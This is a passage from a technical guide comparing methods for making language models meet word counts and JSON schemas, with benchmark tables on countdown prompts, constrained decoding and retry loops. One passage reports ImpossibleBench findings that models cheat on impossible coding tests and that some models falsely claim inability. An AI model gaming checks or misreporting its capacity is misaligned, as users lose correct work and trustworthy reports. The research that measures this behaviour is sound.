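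Long texts were harder. On LIFEBench's exact targets, which go up to 8,192 words, the countdown raised GPT-4.1's average exact match from 4.5% to 39.1%. DeepSeek-V3's results also varied by language. For free text of up to 1,000 units, it matched the target 86.8% of the time in English, counted in words, and 1.0% of the time in Chinese, counted in characters.

Results on the 175 conversational cases varied widely between models.

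| Model | Exact match, plain | Exact match, countdown | Average miss, plain | Average miss, countdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 46.9% | 80.6% | 2.8 words | 28.5 words |
| GPT-4.1 | 9.7% | 74.9% | 9.9 words | 2.7 words |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 8.6% | 73.7% | 14.9 words | 7.6 words |
| GPT-4o | 7.4% | 63.4% | 11.0 words | 1.6 words |
| Qwen3-8B | 2.3% | 40.6% | 23.0 words | 463.6 words |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 6.3% | 33.1% | 13.8 words | 7.3 words |
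| GPT-4o mini | 5.1% | 32.0% | 16.8 words | 54.1 words |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 2.3% | 30.3% | 26.9 words | 51.5 words |

For four of these models, the countdown raised both the exact-match rate and the average miss. A plain instruction usually gives a text of roughly the right length, while a countdown tends to give either an exact text or, when the model fails to keep to the format, one that is far off. Qwen3-8B's failed outputs must have missed by about 780 words on average. The countdown therefore needs a check, even when a near miss would be acceptable.

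Xie and Lee read some of the failed outputs. The reasoning model o4-mini sometimes refused or stopped after the first few markers, possibly because the countdown looks like a request to reveal its private reasoning. GPT-4o mini sometimes ignored the markers and wrote ordinary text. On LIFEBench, 87% of failures were one unit short because the model had joined a marker to its word.

The loss in quality also depended on the model. GPT-4o's score barely moved (5.24 to 5.22), while GPT-4.1 mini's fell from 5.36 to 4.17. For 50-word news summaries, Xie and Lee used ROUGE-L, which measures how much of a reference summary's wording appears in the same order and doesn't need a model as judge. ROUGE-L scores also fell, from 0.160 to 0.143 for GPT-4.1 and from 0.134 to 0.097 for Qwen3-8B.

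The countdown may be most useful for models that respond badly to feedback. In tests by Jiang, Liu and colleagues, Qwen3-8B reached the exact count only 9.6% of the time within eight revisions. With a countdown, it reached the exact count in one call 40.6% of the time on the conversational questions and 90.8% of the time on 50-word news summaries. The tasks differ, and Jiang, Liu and colleagues also required certain phrases, but the gap is large enough to make the countdown worth trying.

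A program can also combine the methods by checking the countdown output and retrying the failures. If the model missed by one word, the program could tell it to add or delete a word. If the model abandoned the format, a fresh attempt is probably better. Xie and Lee didn't test this combination.

*Plan-and-Write* (2025) describes a related one-pass prompt that has the model count words as it writes a draft, then turn that draft into fluent text. The second step can change the length, so the checker should count the words in the final version.

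### What the markers cost

Xie and Lee don't report token counts, so these are rough estimates. If each marker takes three tokens (two brackets and a number), the 61 markers in a 60-word summary add 183 tokens to the summary's own 80, so the model writes more than three times as many tokens as it would without markers. Writing a draft first adds about 80 more, and the instructions add a few hundred input tokens.

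With a long document and a short summary, the markers add little to the price. At the Claude Opus 5.5 prices used earlier, they cost about 0.4 cents, roughly as much as one cached retry and a tenth as much as an uncached one. When the prompt is short and the text is long, output makes up most of the bill, and a countdown costs more than the 2.5 drafts the loop averaged in the early-stopping example.

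The countdown doesn't necessarily save time either. At 52.8 tokens per second, the 60-word summary with markers takes about five seconds to write, while 2.5 ordinary drafts take about four. But the countdown avoids the network delay and repeated prompt processing that each extra call adds.

### Inserting a running count

In Xiao and colleagues' method, a program counts tokens while the model writes. The program pauses generation at the end of each sentence, inserts a note such as `<used_tokens=57>`, and lets the model continue. The prompt explains what the note means. If the target is in words or sentences, the program counts those instead.

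The table shows results for summaries of US government reports, with targets of 100 to 400 words or tokens, or 5 to 30 sentences. A word or token count passed if it came within ten of the target, but a sentence count had to match exactly. DeepSeek-V3 judged the quality of the summaries.

| Model and unit | Pass rate, plain | Pass rate, running count | Quality, plain | Quality, running count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
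| Llama 3.1 8B, words | 14.3% | 43.2% | 4.81 | 4.72 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, tokens | 5.9% | 41.3% | 4.78 | 4.64 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, sentences | 46.6% | 80.1% | 4.58 | 4.63 |
| Qwen3-8B, words | 6.1% | 47.5% | 4.95 | 4.93 |
| Qwen3-8B, tokens | 15.2% | 58.2% | 4.96 | 4.84 |
| Qwen3-8B, sentences | 35.6% | 79.5% | 4.91 | 4.82 |

The running count helped with every unit, but most outputs with a word target still missed it by more than ten words. One likely reason is that the model receives the count only between sentences. The count can guide whether it writes another sentence, but not how long the last one is. A user who needs an exact word count would still have to revise the result.

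A smaller model benefited less reliably. With token targets, Qwen3-4B's pass rate rose from 11.9% to 21.4%, but its average miss rose slightly, from 58 to 61 tokens.

Quality fell more on ELI5, a collection of open questions that call for long explanations. Qwen3-8B's score fell from 7.83 to 6.78 with token targets and from 8.06 to 7.50 with word targets. Xiao and colleagues found that the method sometimes reached the target length by making the answer worse. Adding one worked example to the prompt restored the score for token targets to 7.83 and raised the pass rate from 37.1% to 68.7%. But on the government reports, adding an example cut Qwen3-8B's pass rate for word targets from 47.5% to 17.3%.

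Inserting counts less often seems to preserve text quality. Xiao and colleagues compared their method with their own version of Markergen, an earlier multi-stage system that also inserts counts in the middle of sentences. Markergen used about five times as many tokens and had lower quality scores for every model and unit they tested.

The main obstacle is access. Xiao and colleagues ran the models themselves with vLLM, an open-source program for serving language models, so they could stop and restart generation. Where an interface allows prefilling, a user could imitate this by sending the unfinished text back with the count added, but every sentence would then need its own call. Even on a user's own hardware, the pauses interrupt batched generation, which could slow a busy server.

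### Constrained decoding for JSON

With constrained decoding, a schema that requires a whole number for "age" lets the model write 40 but not "forty".

Black-box users can't block tokens themselves, but they can now send a schema with the request and have the provider block tokens that would violate it. OpenAI's *Structured Outputs* guide lists support from GPT-4o onwards and uses GPT-5.6 in its examples. Anthropic started a public beta in November 2025 with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.1, and its *Structured outputs* guide now says that replies will comply with the schema, with no retries needed for schema violations. Cloud platforms offer the feature too. Google Cloud's *Structured outputs with Anthropic Claude models* lists Claude Opus 4.7 as supported, and AWS's *Get validated JSON results from models* covers Claude and open-weight models.

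OpenAI and Anthropic support only part of the JSON Schema language. OpenAI also warns that a reply may not match the schema if the model refuses for safety reasons or reaches its token limit. A validator is therefore still useful with schema enforcement switched on.

*Good-Enough Structured Generation* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, NeurIPS 2025 workshop) measures how much the limits matter. It compares the providers' structured output with a retry loop on the 9,558 schemas that Geng, Cooper and colleagues (2025) collected from real software for *JSONSchemaBench*, a test of constrained decoding. The loop retried up to five times, either blind or with the validator's error messages. Coverage is the share of schemas for which a method produced valid output.

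| Model | Method | First attempt | Final coverage | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | Structured output | 50.2% | 50.2% | 1.7 s |
| GPT-5 nano | Blind retries | 86% | 94% | 4.1 s |
| GPT-5 nano | Retries with error messages | 86% | 94% | 3.6 s |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Structured output | 77.9% | 77.9% | 1.9 s |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Blind retries | 91% | 97% | 3.2 s |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Retries with error messages | 91% | 98% | 3.1 s |

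Most of the loop's advantage over constrained decoding appeared before any retry. GPT-5 nano's first attempt was valid for 86% of schemas without constrained decoding, 36 percentage points more than with it. Retries added eight percentage points and about two seconds.

This is probably because the providers rejected many schemas outright. Geng and colleagues had found that the commercial systems covered fewer schemas than nearly all the open-source ones, but were very reliable on the schemas they accepted. When OpenAI launched the feature in August 2024, software developer Simon Willison noted that it required every object in a schema to forbid undeclared fields.

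Some rules are also hard to enforce token by token. Constrained decoding typically relies on a context-free grammar, a set of rules for building valid text piece by piece. Numerical limits and conditions that link separate fields, such as requiring a postcode only when the country is France, are hard to express in such a grammar. A validator can test both once the output is complete.

The advantage depended heavily on the kind of schema. The next table gives final coverage for GPT-5 nano with reasoning.

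| Schemas | Structured output | Blind retries | Retries with error messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Function calls | 97.0% | 98.8% | 98.8% |
| Kubernetes settings | 59.9% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| GitHub, easy | 73.9% | 98.9% | 99.1% |
| GitHub, hard | 33.4% | 91.7% | 95.5% |
| GitHub, largest | 9.5% | 86.6% | 92.1% |

The loop gained less than two points on function calls. Error messages helped mainly on the hardest schemas, adding 5.5 points in the largest GitHub group. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, they added 6.2 points on the hard GitHub schemas and 6.1 on the largest. Elsewhere, retrying without them worked about as well.

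With reasoning, GPT-5 nano averages about 64% for structured output and 98% for retries with error messages, when each group is weighted by its number of schemas. The first table's figures of 50.2% and 94% are well below these and probably come from runs without reasoning. Retries with error messages do much better than structured output in both sets of results.

Providers may have widened their support since 2025, so the simplest test is to send the schema and see whether the provider accepts it. If the provider rejects it, the user can remove the unsupported rules, use constrained decoding to enforce the rest, and check the output against the removed rules with a validator. The loop then retries only when the output breaks one of the removed rules. None of these studies tested this arrangement.

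JSON also favours the loop because models are trained on so much of it. For a format that is rare in training data, first attempts would fail more often, and constrained decoding might be the better choice.

### Whether enforcing JSON makes answers worse

Valid JSON can contain a wrong answer. *The Constraint Tax* (Ray, 2026) describes a small model that turned a request for a 30-minute meeting into a valid calendar entry lasting 180 minutes. Researchers disagree about how often constrained decoding causes such errors.

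Two studies separate the effect of asking for a format from the effect of enforcing it. *The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) tested six open-weight models on mathematics, science and logic problems in four formats, including JSON. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (Verma, 2026) tested three open-weight models on 200 school mathematics problems in JSON.

| Study and model | Change from asking | Further change from enforcing |
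|---|---|---|
| *The Format Tax*, six-model average | −3.9 points | −1.6 points |
| Verma, Qwen3-8B | +4.2 points | −1.2 points |
| Verma, gpt-oss-20b | +5.7 points | −4.4 points |
| Verma, Llama 3.1 8B | −3.4 points | −25.3 points |

*The Format Tax* attributes the drop in performance mainly to requesting a format, while Verma attributes it mainly to enforcing one. Verma's conclusion is based largely on the results for Llama 3.1, since the other two models still did better with enforced JSON than with free text.

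Ray's results for models with up to 3 billion parameters also look bad for enforcement. In the main test, enforcement raised the share of valid outputs from 61.5% to 100% but lowered answer accuracy from 19.7% to 11.0%. In the calendar test, all outputs were valid with or without enforcement, yet enforcement lowered the share of correct entries from 91.5% to 48.0%. Nearly all the errors were wrong durations from a single model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, so the cause may be specific. Another model, SmolLM2, became more accurate with enforcement.

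Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, argue that enforcement does no harm in a fair comparison. Suppose the model has finished reasoning and would give the correct answer, written as a particular series of tokens, with probability P. At each step t along that series, let Z_t be the share of probability on tokens that the schema allows. Removing the other tokens scales up the rest, so the probability of the correct answer becomes

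P / (Z_1 × Z_2 × … × Z_T),

where T is the number of tokens in the answer. No Z_t is above 1, so the result is never smaller than P. If P is 0.6 and the only blocked tokens would have taken 20% of the probability at the first step, the new probability is 0.6/0.8 = 0.75.

The proof assumes that the schema allows the correct answer and that the reasoning stays the same, so it doesn't rule out harm when the schema also restricts the text in which the model works out its answer. With an answer-only schema, like the one in Ray's main test, the model can't write out any working.

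Nguyen and colleagues also tested eleven open-weight models with and without enforcement, keeping the prompt and output format the same. Accuracy with enforcement was consistently equal or higher. They attribute most of the losses in earlier work to comparisons that also changed the prompt or the format.

The formula also shows that constrained decoding, unlike blind resampling, can change the relative proportions of valid texts, because it divides each text's probability by a product that differs from text to text.

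The results for commercial models are the most relevant to black-box users. In *The Format Tax*, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast were slightly more accurate with enforced JSON than with free text, by 1.6 and 4.3 points on average. With JSON, GPT-5.4 nano lost 2.0 points on science questions and gained on the other two sets. It did much worse in other formats, losing 59.4 points on mathematics with enforced XML because it often wrote placeholders instead of doing the calculation.

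A retry loop avoids any loss of accuracy from constrained decoding, but not the loss from asking for JSON in the prompt. Letting the model answer freely and then asking it to convert the answer in a second call avoids most of both losses. Across 72 comparisons with open-weight models, this significantly improved accuracy in 42 and worsened it in two. Having the model reason before it gives the formatted answer improved accuracy in 43 and worsened it in 11, and needs no second call. *Thinking Before Constraining* (2026) similarly separates reasoning from formatting, but in one pass, by applying the constraint only after the model has finished reasoning. This adds only 5 to 20 tokens, but the user has to control decoding.

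None of these methods checks whether the content is right. Verma found that, on a test of function calls, enforcing the schema raised Qwen3-8B's valid outputs from 84.5% to 100% but its correct calls only from 52.0% to 57.5%. Llama 3.1 8B's outputs were already all valid, and its correct calls stayed at 55.5%. If code can test the content, for example by comparing a meeting's length with the length requested, the checker should include that test.

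### Choosing a method

The table suggests where to start. A pilot on the actual task should decide whether to stay there.

| Situation | Method to try first | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Word count within about 10% | Plain prompt, with unit conversion or target shifting if needed, then revision | One revision took Llama 3 8B from 79.7% to 97.6% at 50 words |
| Exact word count, strong recent model | Plain prompt, then measured feedback | The best models of 2026 succeed about 99% of the time within eight revisions |
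| Exact word count, only one call possible | Draft, then countdown | GPT-4.1 matched the tested loop on length without retries |
| Exact word count, model that responds badly to feedback | Countdown with a check | Qwen3-8B did far better with a countdown than with revisions, though on different tasks |
| Long text, user controls generation | Running count, then revision if the length must be exact | It cuts large misses, but most word counts stay more than ten words off |
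| JSON schema that the provider accepts | Structured output, plus checks on the content | One call is usually enough, and recent commercial models lose little or no accuracy |
| JSON schema that the provider rejects | Retry loop with error messages | Coverage reached 94% to 98%, for one to three extra seconds |
| JSON answers to hard questions, small open-weight model | Free answer, then conversion in a second call | It recovers most of the accuracy lost to formatting |

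## How the loop fails and what happens to quality

With any drafting method, some inputs will use up their retries before a draft passes. The measured errors in the program's log often show why, and the best next step depends on the cause. A draft can also pass the check but be a bad summary, and the log doesn't show this.

The table shows invented logs for a 60-word target.

| Lengths of successive drafts | Likely problem | What to try |
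|---|---|---|
| 75, 74, 74, 74 | The model barely changes the draft | A fresh draft, without the history |
| 75, 48, 70, 51 | The model overshoots in both directions | A request for a smaller change |
| 82, 80, 81, then 83, 81 after a fresh start | The required content may not fit | A closer look at the constraint |

### Drafts that hardly change

In work on Java annotations, Teuber and Beckert noticed that GPT-4o sometimes got stuck on a wrong answer, making small changes when a correct answer needed larger ones. They suspect this partly explains why feedback did no better than starting again.

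In *Imperfect Visual Verification for Code Edition*, Reux, Acher and colleagues (2026) studied the same problem in drawings written as code. One model edited the drawing, a checking model commented on the result, and the first model revised it up to four times. The researchers examined 138 randomly chosen revision steps by hand. Most revisions left the drawing's quality unchanged, mainly because the weaker of the two editing models, Qwen3-VL-30B, couldn't apply the feedback. It sometimes ignored the comments or made changes that didn't show in the drawing, such as reformatting the code.

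A program that only tests whether the text has changed would count such revisions as progress. *Do Language Models Converge to Themselves?* (2026) describes a similar pattern in repeated revisions of scientific abstracts. Most edits came in the first few rounds, and a model could keep adjusting punctuation and hyphens after the text had essentially settled. For a length constraint, comparing measured errors is therefore better than comparing texts. If the program has twice asked for a cut of about 15 words and the length has moved by no more than one word each time, the model is probably stuck.

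### When to start again

Bilal and colleagues' method starts a fresh attempt whenever a revision reproduces its input exactly. It reached 84.6% accuracy on MATH-500, compared with 81.5% without the fresh attempts. On one set of competition problems, stopping as soon as a revision left the final answer unchanged scored 2.2 points higher than waiting for an exact repeat.

Their system always chose the most probable token when revising, so if one revision left the text unchanged, the next would too. A black-box user who can't remove the randomness can't be sure of this, but one unchanged revision is still a reason to consider starting over.

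For code, the evidence favours restarting early. Adnan and Kuhn (2025), in *The Debugging Decay Index*, measured how much each debugging attempt contributed on HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems. For most models, the contribution fell by 60% to 80% within two or three attempts. They modelled the decline as

E(t) = E₀e^(−λt),

where E₀ is the share of problems solved at the first attempt, t is the number of debugging attempts and λ is the rate of decline. Effectiveness has fallen by 80% when t = ln(5)/λ. For Llama 3.1 8B, λ is 1.11, so t is 1.45, which they round up to two attempts.

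They then cleared the whole conversation at that point and gave the model only the original problem, keeping the total at six attempts. The table compares this with continuous debugging and with restarting earlier, when effectiveness has halved.

| Model | Restart points (50%, 80%) | No restart | Restart at 50% | Restart at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1, 2 | 72.6% | 82.3% | 81.7% |
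| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 16B | 1, 2 | 84.1% | 92.1% | 90.2% |
| Mistral | 2, 4 | 54.3% | 62.8% | 57.3% |
| Codestral 22B | 3, 5 | 89.0% | 88.4% | 91.5% |
| Phi-4 14B | 1, 3 | 93.3% | 93.9% | 96.3% |

Llama solved 16 more problems with an early restart, and Codestral solved one fewer. The gains may be slightly inflated, because Adnan and Kuhn calculated the restart points from the same problems.

Revision can stay useful for more attempts when the constraint is text length. In Retkowski and Waibel's experiment with 200-word summaries, even the fifth revision succeeded more often than a fresh draft did at that stage, so restarting after two revisions would have been a mistake with Llama 3. A sensible rule for length is to keep revising while the error shrinks and to restart after two revisions without improvement.

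The restart prompt can also mention the failures. *CoRefine* (2026) includes a mathematics prompt with a shortened history, a warning that the earlier approaches may have fundamental problems, and a request for a completely different method. That makes sense when the approach is wrong. For a summary that is only too long, the original prompt uses fewer tokens and doesn't show the model its old draft again.

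### Overshooting the target

Suppose each revision asks the model to correct the full error of e words, and the model changes the length by c times that amount. The next error is then (1 − c)e. Each revision halves the error when c is 0.5 or 1.5, but at 1.5 the error also changes sign, so the drafts alternate between too long and too short. At c = 2, the drafts alternate between the same two lengths indefinitely, and above 2 the error grows with each revision.

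In the second log in the first table, the program asked the model to delete 15 words, and the model deleted 27. When asked to add 12, the model added 22, and when asked to delete 10, it deleted 19. So c is about 1.8 each time. The closest draft is nine words short, so the next message should ask for 9/1.8 = 5 more words. It should leave out the 60-word target, which would conflict with the request for 5.

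Real revisions also vary at random, so this correction can bring the drafts close to the target without reliably removing the last word or two of error. If the errors are already small and switch between too long and too short, hitting the exact count is partly luck, and revising the closest draft several times in parallel may work better.

Revisions can also move the length away from the target without regularly swinging above and below it. For 200-word summaries, Retkowski and Waibel report that most revisions brought the length closer and only a small percentage made it worse. With a 500-character target, 9.9% of summaries still failed after five revisions. If the passing summaries missed by about 25 characters on average, the failures must have missed by about 140, nearly as much as the failed first drafts.

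### Constraints the content cannot meet

Some constraints are impossible to meet, and code can often detect this before the first call. A 12-word headline can't contain three required phrases that add up to 14 words. Other conflicts depend on the source document. If a schema requires a phone number and the document has none, the model can pass the validator only by inventing one, unless the schema allows an empty value.

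More retries can make a model more likely to pass the check by cheating. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) altered the tests in coding benchmarks to contradict the written specification. They told models to follow the specification, so any program that passed the tests violated those instructions. On tasks from real software projects, allowing up to ten submissions with feedback raised the average pass rate on the original, solvable tasks from 80% to 83% and the cheating rate on the impossible ones from 33% to 38%.

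Some models cheated much less when they could give up. Zhong and colleagues let models end the task by returning a fixed phrase that asked for human intervention. This cut GPT-5's cheating rate from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, but had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1. A stricter prompt also reduced GPT-5's cheating. On a set of shorter problems, it cheated 92% of the time with a loose prompt and 1% with one that told it to stop and explain if a test was flawed.

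A retry message for text can offer the same exit, for example by telling the model to reply "cannot fit" if the required facts need more than 60 words. Someone should read a sample of those replies, because LIFEBench (Zhang et al.) found that some models falsely claimed to be unable to write texts of the requested length.

### Drafts that pass and miss the point

A word counter checks only length. Suppose the limit is 60 words, and a 75-word summary ends by saying that the council has approved a bridge but work can't start until a court rules on an appeal. The program asks the model to delete 15 words, and the model removes the part about the appeal. The new draft passes, but readers will think construction is about to begin.

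Conversely, the model may pad a draft that is too short. It can bring a 51-word draft to 60 words by adding "This is an important development for the local community." Both changes follow the retry message. The checker's false-accept rate for length is still zero, because the constraint never required the missing fact.

A draft can also stop mid-sentence, particularly if the program cuts it off at the limit. *Controlling Summarization Length Through EOS Token Weighting* (2025) counts cut-off sentences as a sign of unnatural truncation. Its method avoids them by making the model more likely to end the text, but that requires control over decoding.

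Code can catch some of these faults by testing whether the text ends with a full stop, whether any sentence appears twice, and whether each number in the draft also appears in the source. It can also list the names and figures in the first draft and flag revisions that lose any of them. That last check follows Reux and colleagues' advice to check what an edit preserved as well as what it changed. A flagged revision should usually get a closer look, not an automatic rejection, since a shorter summary has to leave something out.

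Changes in meaning are harder to detect. Many systems check facts with a natural language inference model, which judges whether one text follows from another. *Beyond Truncation* (2026) notes that these models rely on overlapping words, so a sentence that has lost its "not" might still seem consistent with the source. Reading a sample of passing drafts next to their sources remains the safest check.

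### Measured effects on quality

The published tests showed little loss of quality, but they would not detect many of these faults. Gu and colleagues used three versions of ROUGE, the word-overlap score from the countdown tests. ROUGE-1 counts the words a summary shares with a reference, ROUGE-2 counts shared pairs of neighbouring words, and ROUGE-L considers word order. In their main test on news summaries, no score for any of the six models changed by more than 0.01. Llama 3.1's ROUGE-L stayed at 0.24.

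ROUGE measures word overlap with a reference summary, so an inaccurate summary can score higher than an accurate one. If the reference is "The council did not approve the bridge", the sentence "The council did approve the bridge" shares six words with it and has a ROUGE-1 score of 0.92, though it means the opposite. "Councillors rejected the plan for a crossing" is correct and scores 0.14. The loop's summaries were also exactly as long as the reference, which may have raised their scores slightly and hidden a small loss of quality.

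Retkowski and Waibel had GPT-4o compare their Llama 3 summaries with ordinary ones, using 100 pairs for each of 11 target lengths. Revised summaries won 50.8% of the comparisons, close to the 50.3% for filtered ones. The margin of error for each average is about three percentage points, so a large effect on quality is unlikely within this sample. Summaries from prompts with a converted unit of length won more often, at 61.9%.

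However, the sample probably understates the effect of heavy revision. The comparison used the pairs with the smallest difference in length, to stop GPT-4o from favouring longer texts. That would tend to exclude summaries that revision had shortened a lot. With a 50-word target, about 80% of first drafts pass, so many of the "revised" summaries were probably unrevised first drafts.

They also measured perplexity, using a version of Llama 3 without instruction training, and concluded that quality did not degrade. That is fair for word targets. With a 150-character target, though, one round of revision raised the average perplexity of passing summaries from 27.4 to 31.3, so the text became less predictable. This may be because the wording was more compressed, not because the writing was worse.

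Gu and colleagues also report large gains in win rate against a set of reference answers, but these are hard to interpret because any answer over the length limit lost automatically. GPT-4's win rate on general instructions rose from 30.2% to 92.0%, while the share of its answers within the limit rose from 37.2% to 99.2%. Dividing the win rate by that share gives a rough estimate of how often the answers within the limit won.

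| Model and task | Within limit | Win rate | Estimated win rate within limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, general instructions | 92.2% → 99.8% | 76.5% → 83.5% | 83% → 84% |
| Llama 3.1, general instructions | 91.6% → 99.8% | 71.6% → 76.7% | 78% → 77% |
| GPT-3.5, general instructions | 91.5% → 100% | 57.0% → 65.3% | 62% → 65% |
| GPT-4, general instructions | 37.2% → 99.2% | 30.2% → 92.0% | 81% → 93% |
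| Llama 3, MT-Bench | 78.8% → 100% | 41.1% → 42.1% | 52% → 42% |
| Llama 3.1, MT-Bench | 80.4% → 98.8% | 35.2% → 42.9% | 44% → 43% |
| GPT-3.5, MT-Bench | 87.9% → 98.6% | 24.6% → 27.3% | 28% → 28% |
| GPT-4, MT-Bench | 54.7% → 98.8% | 27.4% → 63.7% | 50% → 64% |

For most of these models, the higher win rate comes almost entirely from avoiding automatic losses. GPT-4's answers may also have improved, and Llama 3's on MT-Bench may have become worse. But the answers that newly met the limit are to different questions, possibly harder ones, so neither change reliably measures quality.

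Revising a draft that already passes adds risk for no benefit. Reux and colleagues tested a checker that always replied that the requested edit was missing, even when it was there. Gemini 3 Flash had made about 75 of 100 edits perfectly on the first attempt, but it did worse after revising in response to this checker. A checker that recognised correct drawings by comparing them with known good ones raised the number to as many as 85, largely because it stopped the revisions once a drawing was correct. A word count shows just as clearly when to stop, though only for length.

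### When the retries run out

A limit is hard if the recipient can't use any output outside it, as with a form that rejects long entries. It is soft if output slightly outside it is still usable but less convenient. The available fallbacks depend on which kind of limit applies.

| Fallback | Soft limit | Hard limit |
|---|---|---|
| Return the closest draft | Good default | No use, since every draft has failed |
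| Edit the draft by program | Seldom worth the risk | Good for a maximum, risky for an exact count |
| Widen the tolerance | Good if the program records it | Not possible |
| Switch method or model | Worthwhile if the closest draft is far off | Worth trying before giving up |
| Report failure | Only if no draft is close enough | Necessary if nothing else works |

If the limit is soft, the program can recheck its saved drafts with a wider tolerance, which needs no new calls. It should report the draft's actual length with the text, so the user knows it missed the original target.

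For a hard maximum, removing a whole sentence is usually safer than cutting at the last permitted word. The program could try removing each sentence in turn, keep the versions that fit, and have a person or a model choose between them. The most useful draft to save for this kind of editing is one that is slightly too long. LIFEBench similarly scores texts that are too long more leniently than texts that are too short, because someone can delete the excess.

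*Beyond Truncation* proposes testing whether a shortening method preserves more content than cutting the original text off at the same length. A pilot can apply this test to revisions. If 60-word revisions preserve no more of the important facts than the first 60 words of the original drafts, removing sentences by program will probably do as well and save the model calls.

Using code to fix an exact word count is risky, because deleting arbitrary words to reach the count can break the grammar or change the meaning. For JSON, code can safely turn the text "40" into the number 40 or remove a field that the schema doesn't allow. It shouldn't fill in a missing value that the source doesn't contain.

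Switching methods makes the most sense when the log shows the same failure after a fresh start. The program might try a countdown prompt, or a model that followed corrections better in the pilot. This requires reserving a small number of calls in advance.

If no draft passes, the program should return a clear failure status with the closest draft, its measured error and the reason for stopping. An editor can often cut a 62-word summary to 60 words in a few seconds, but only if they know it is too long.
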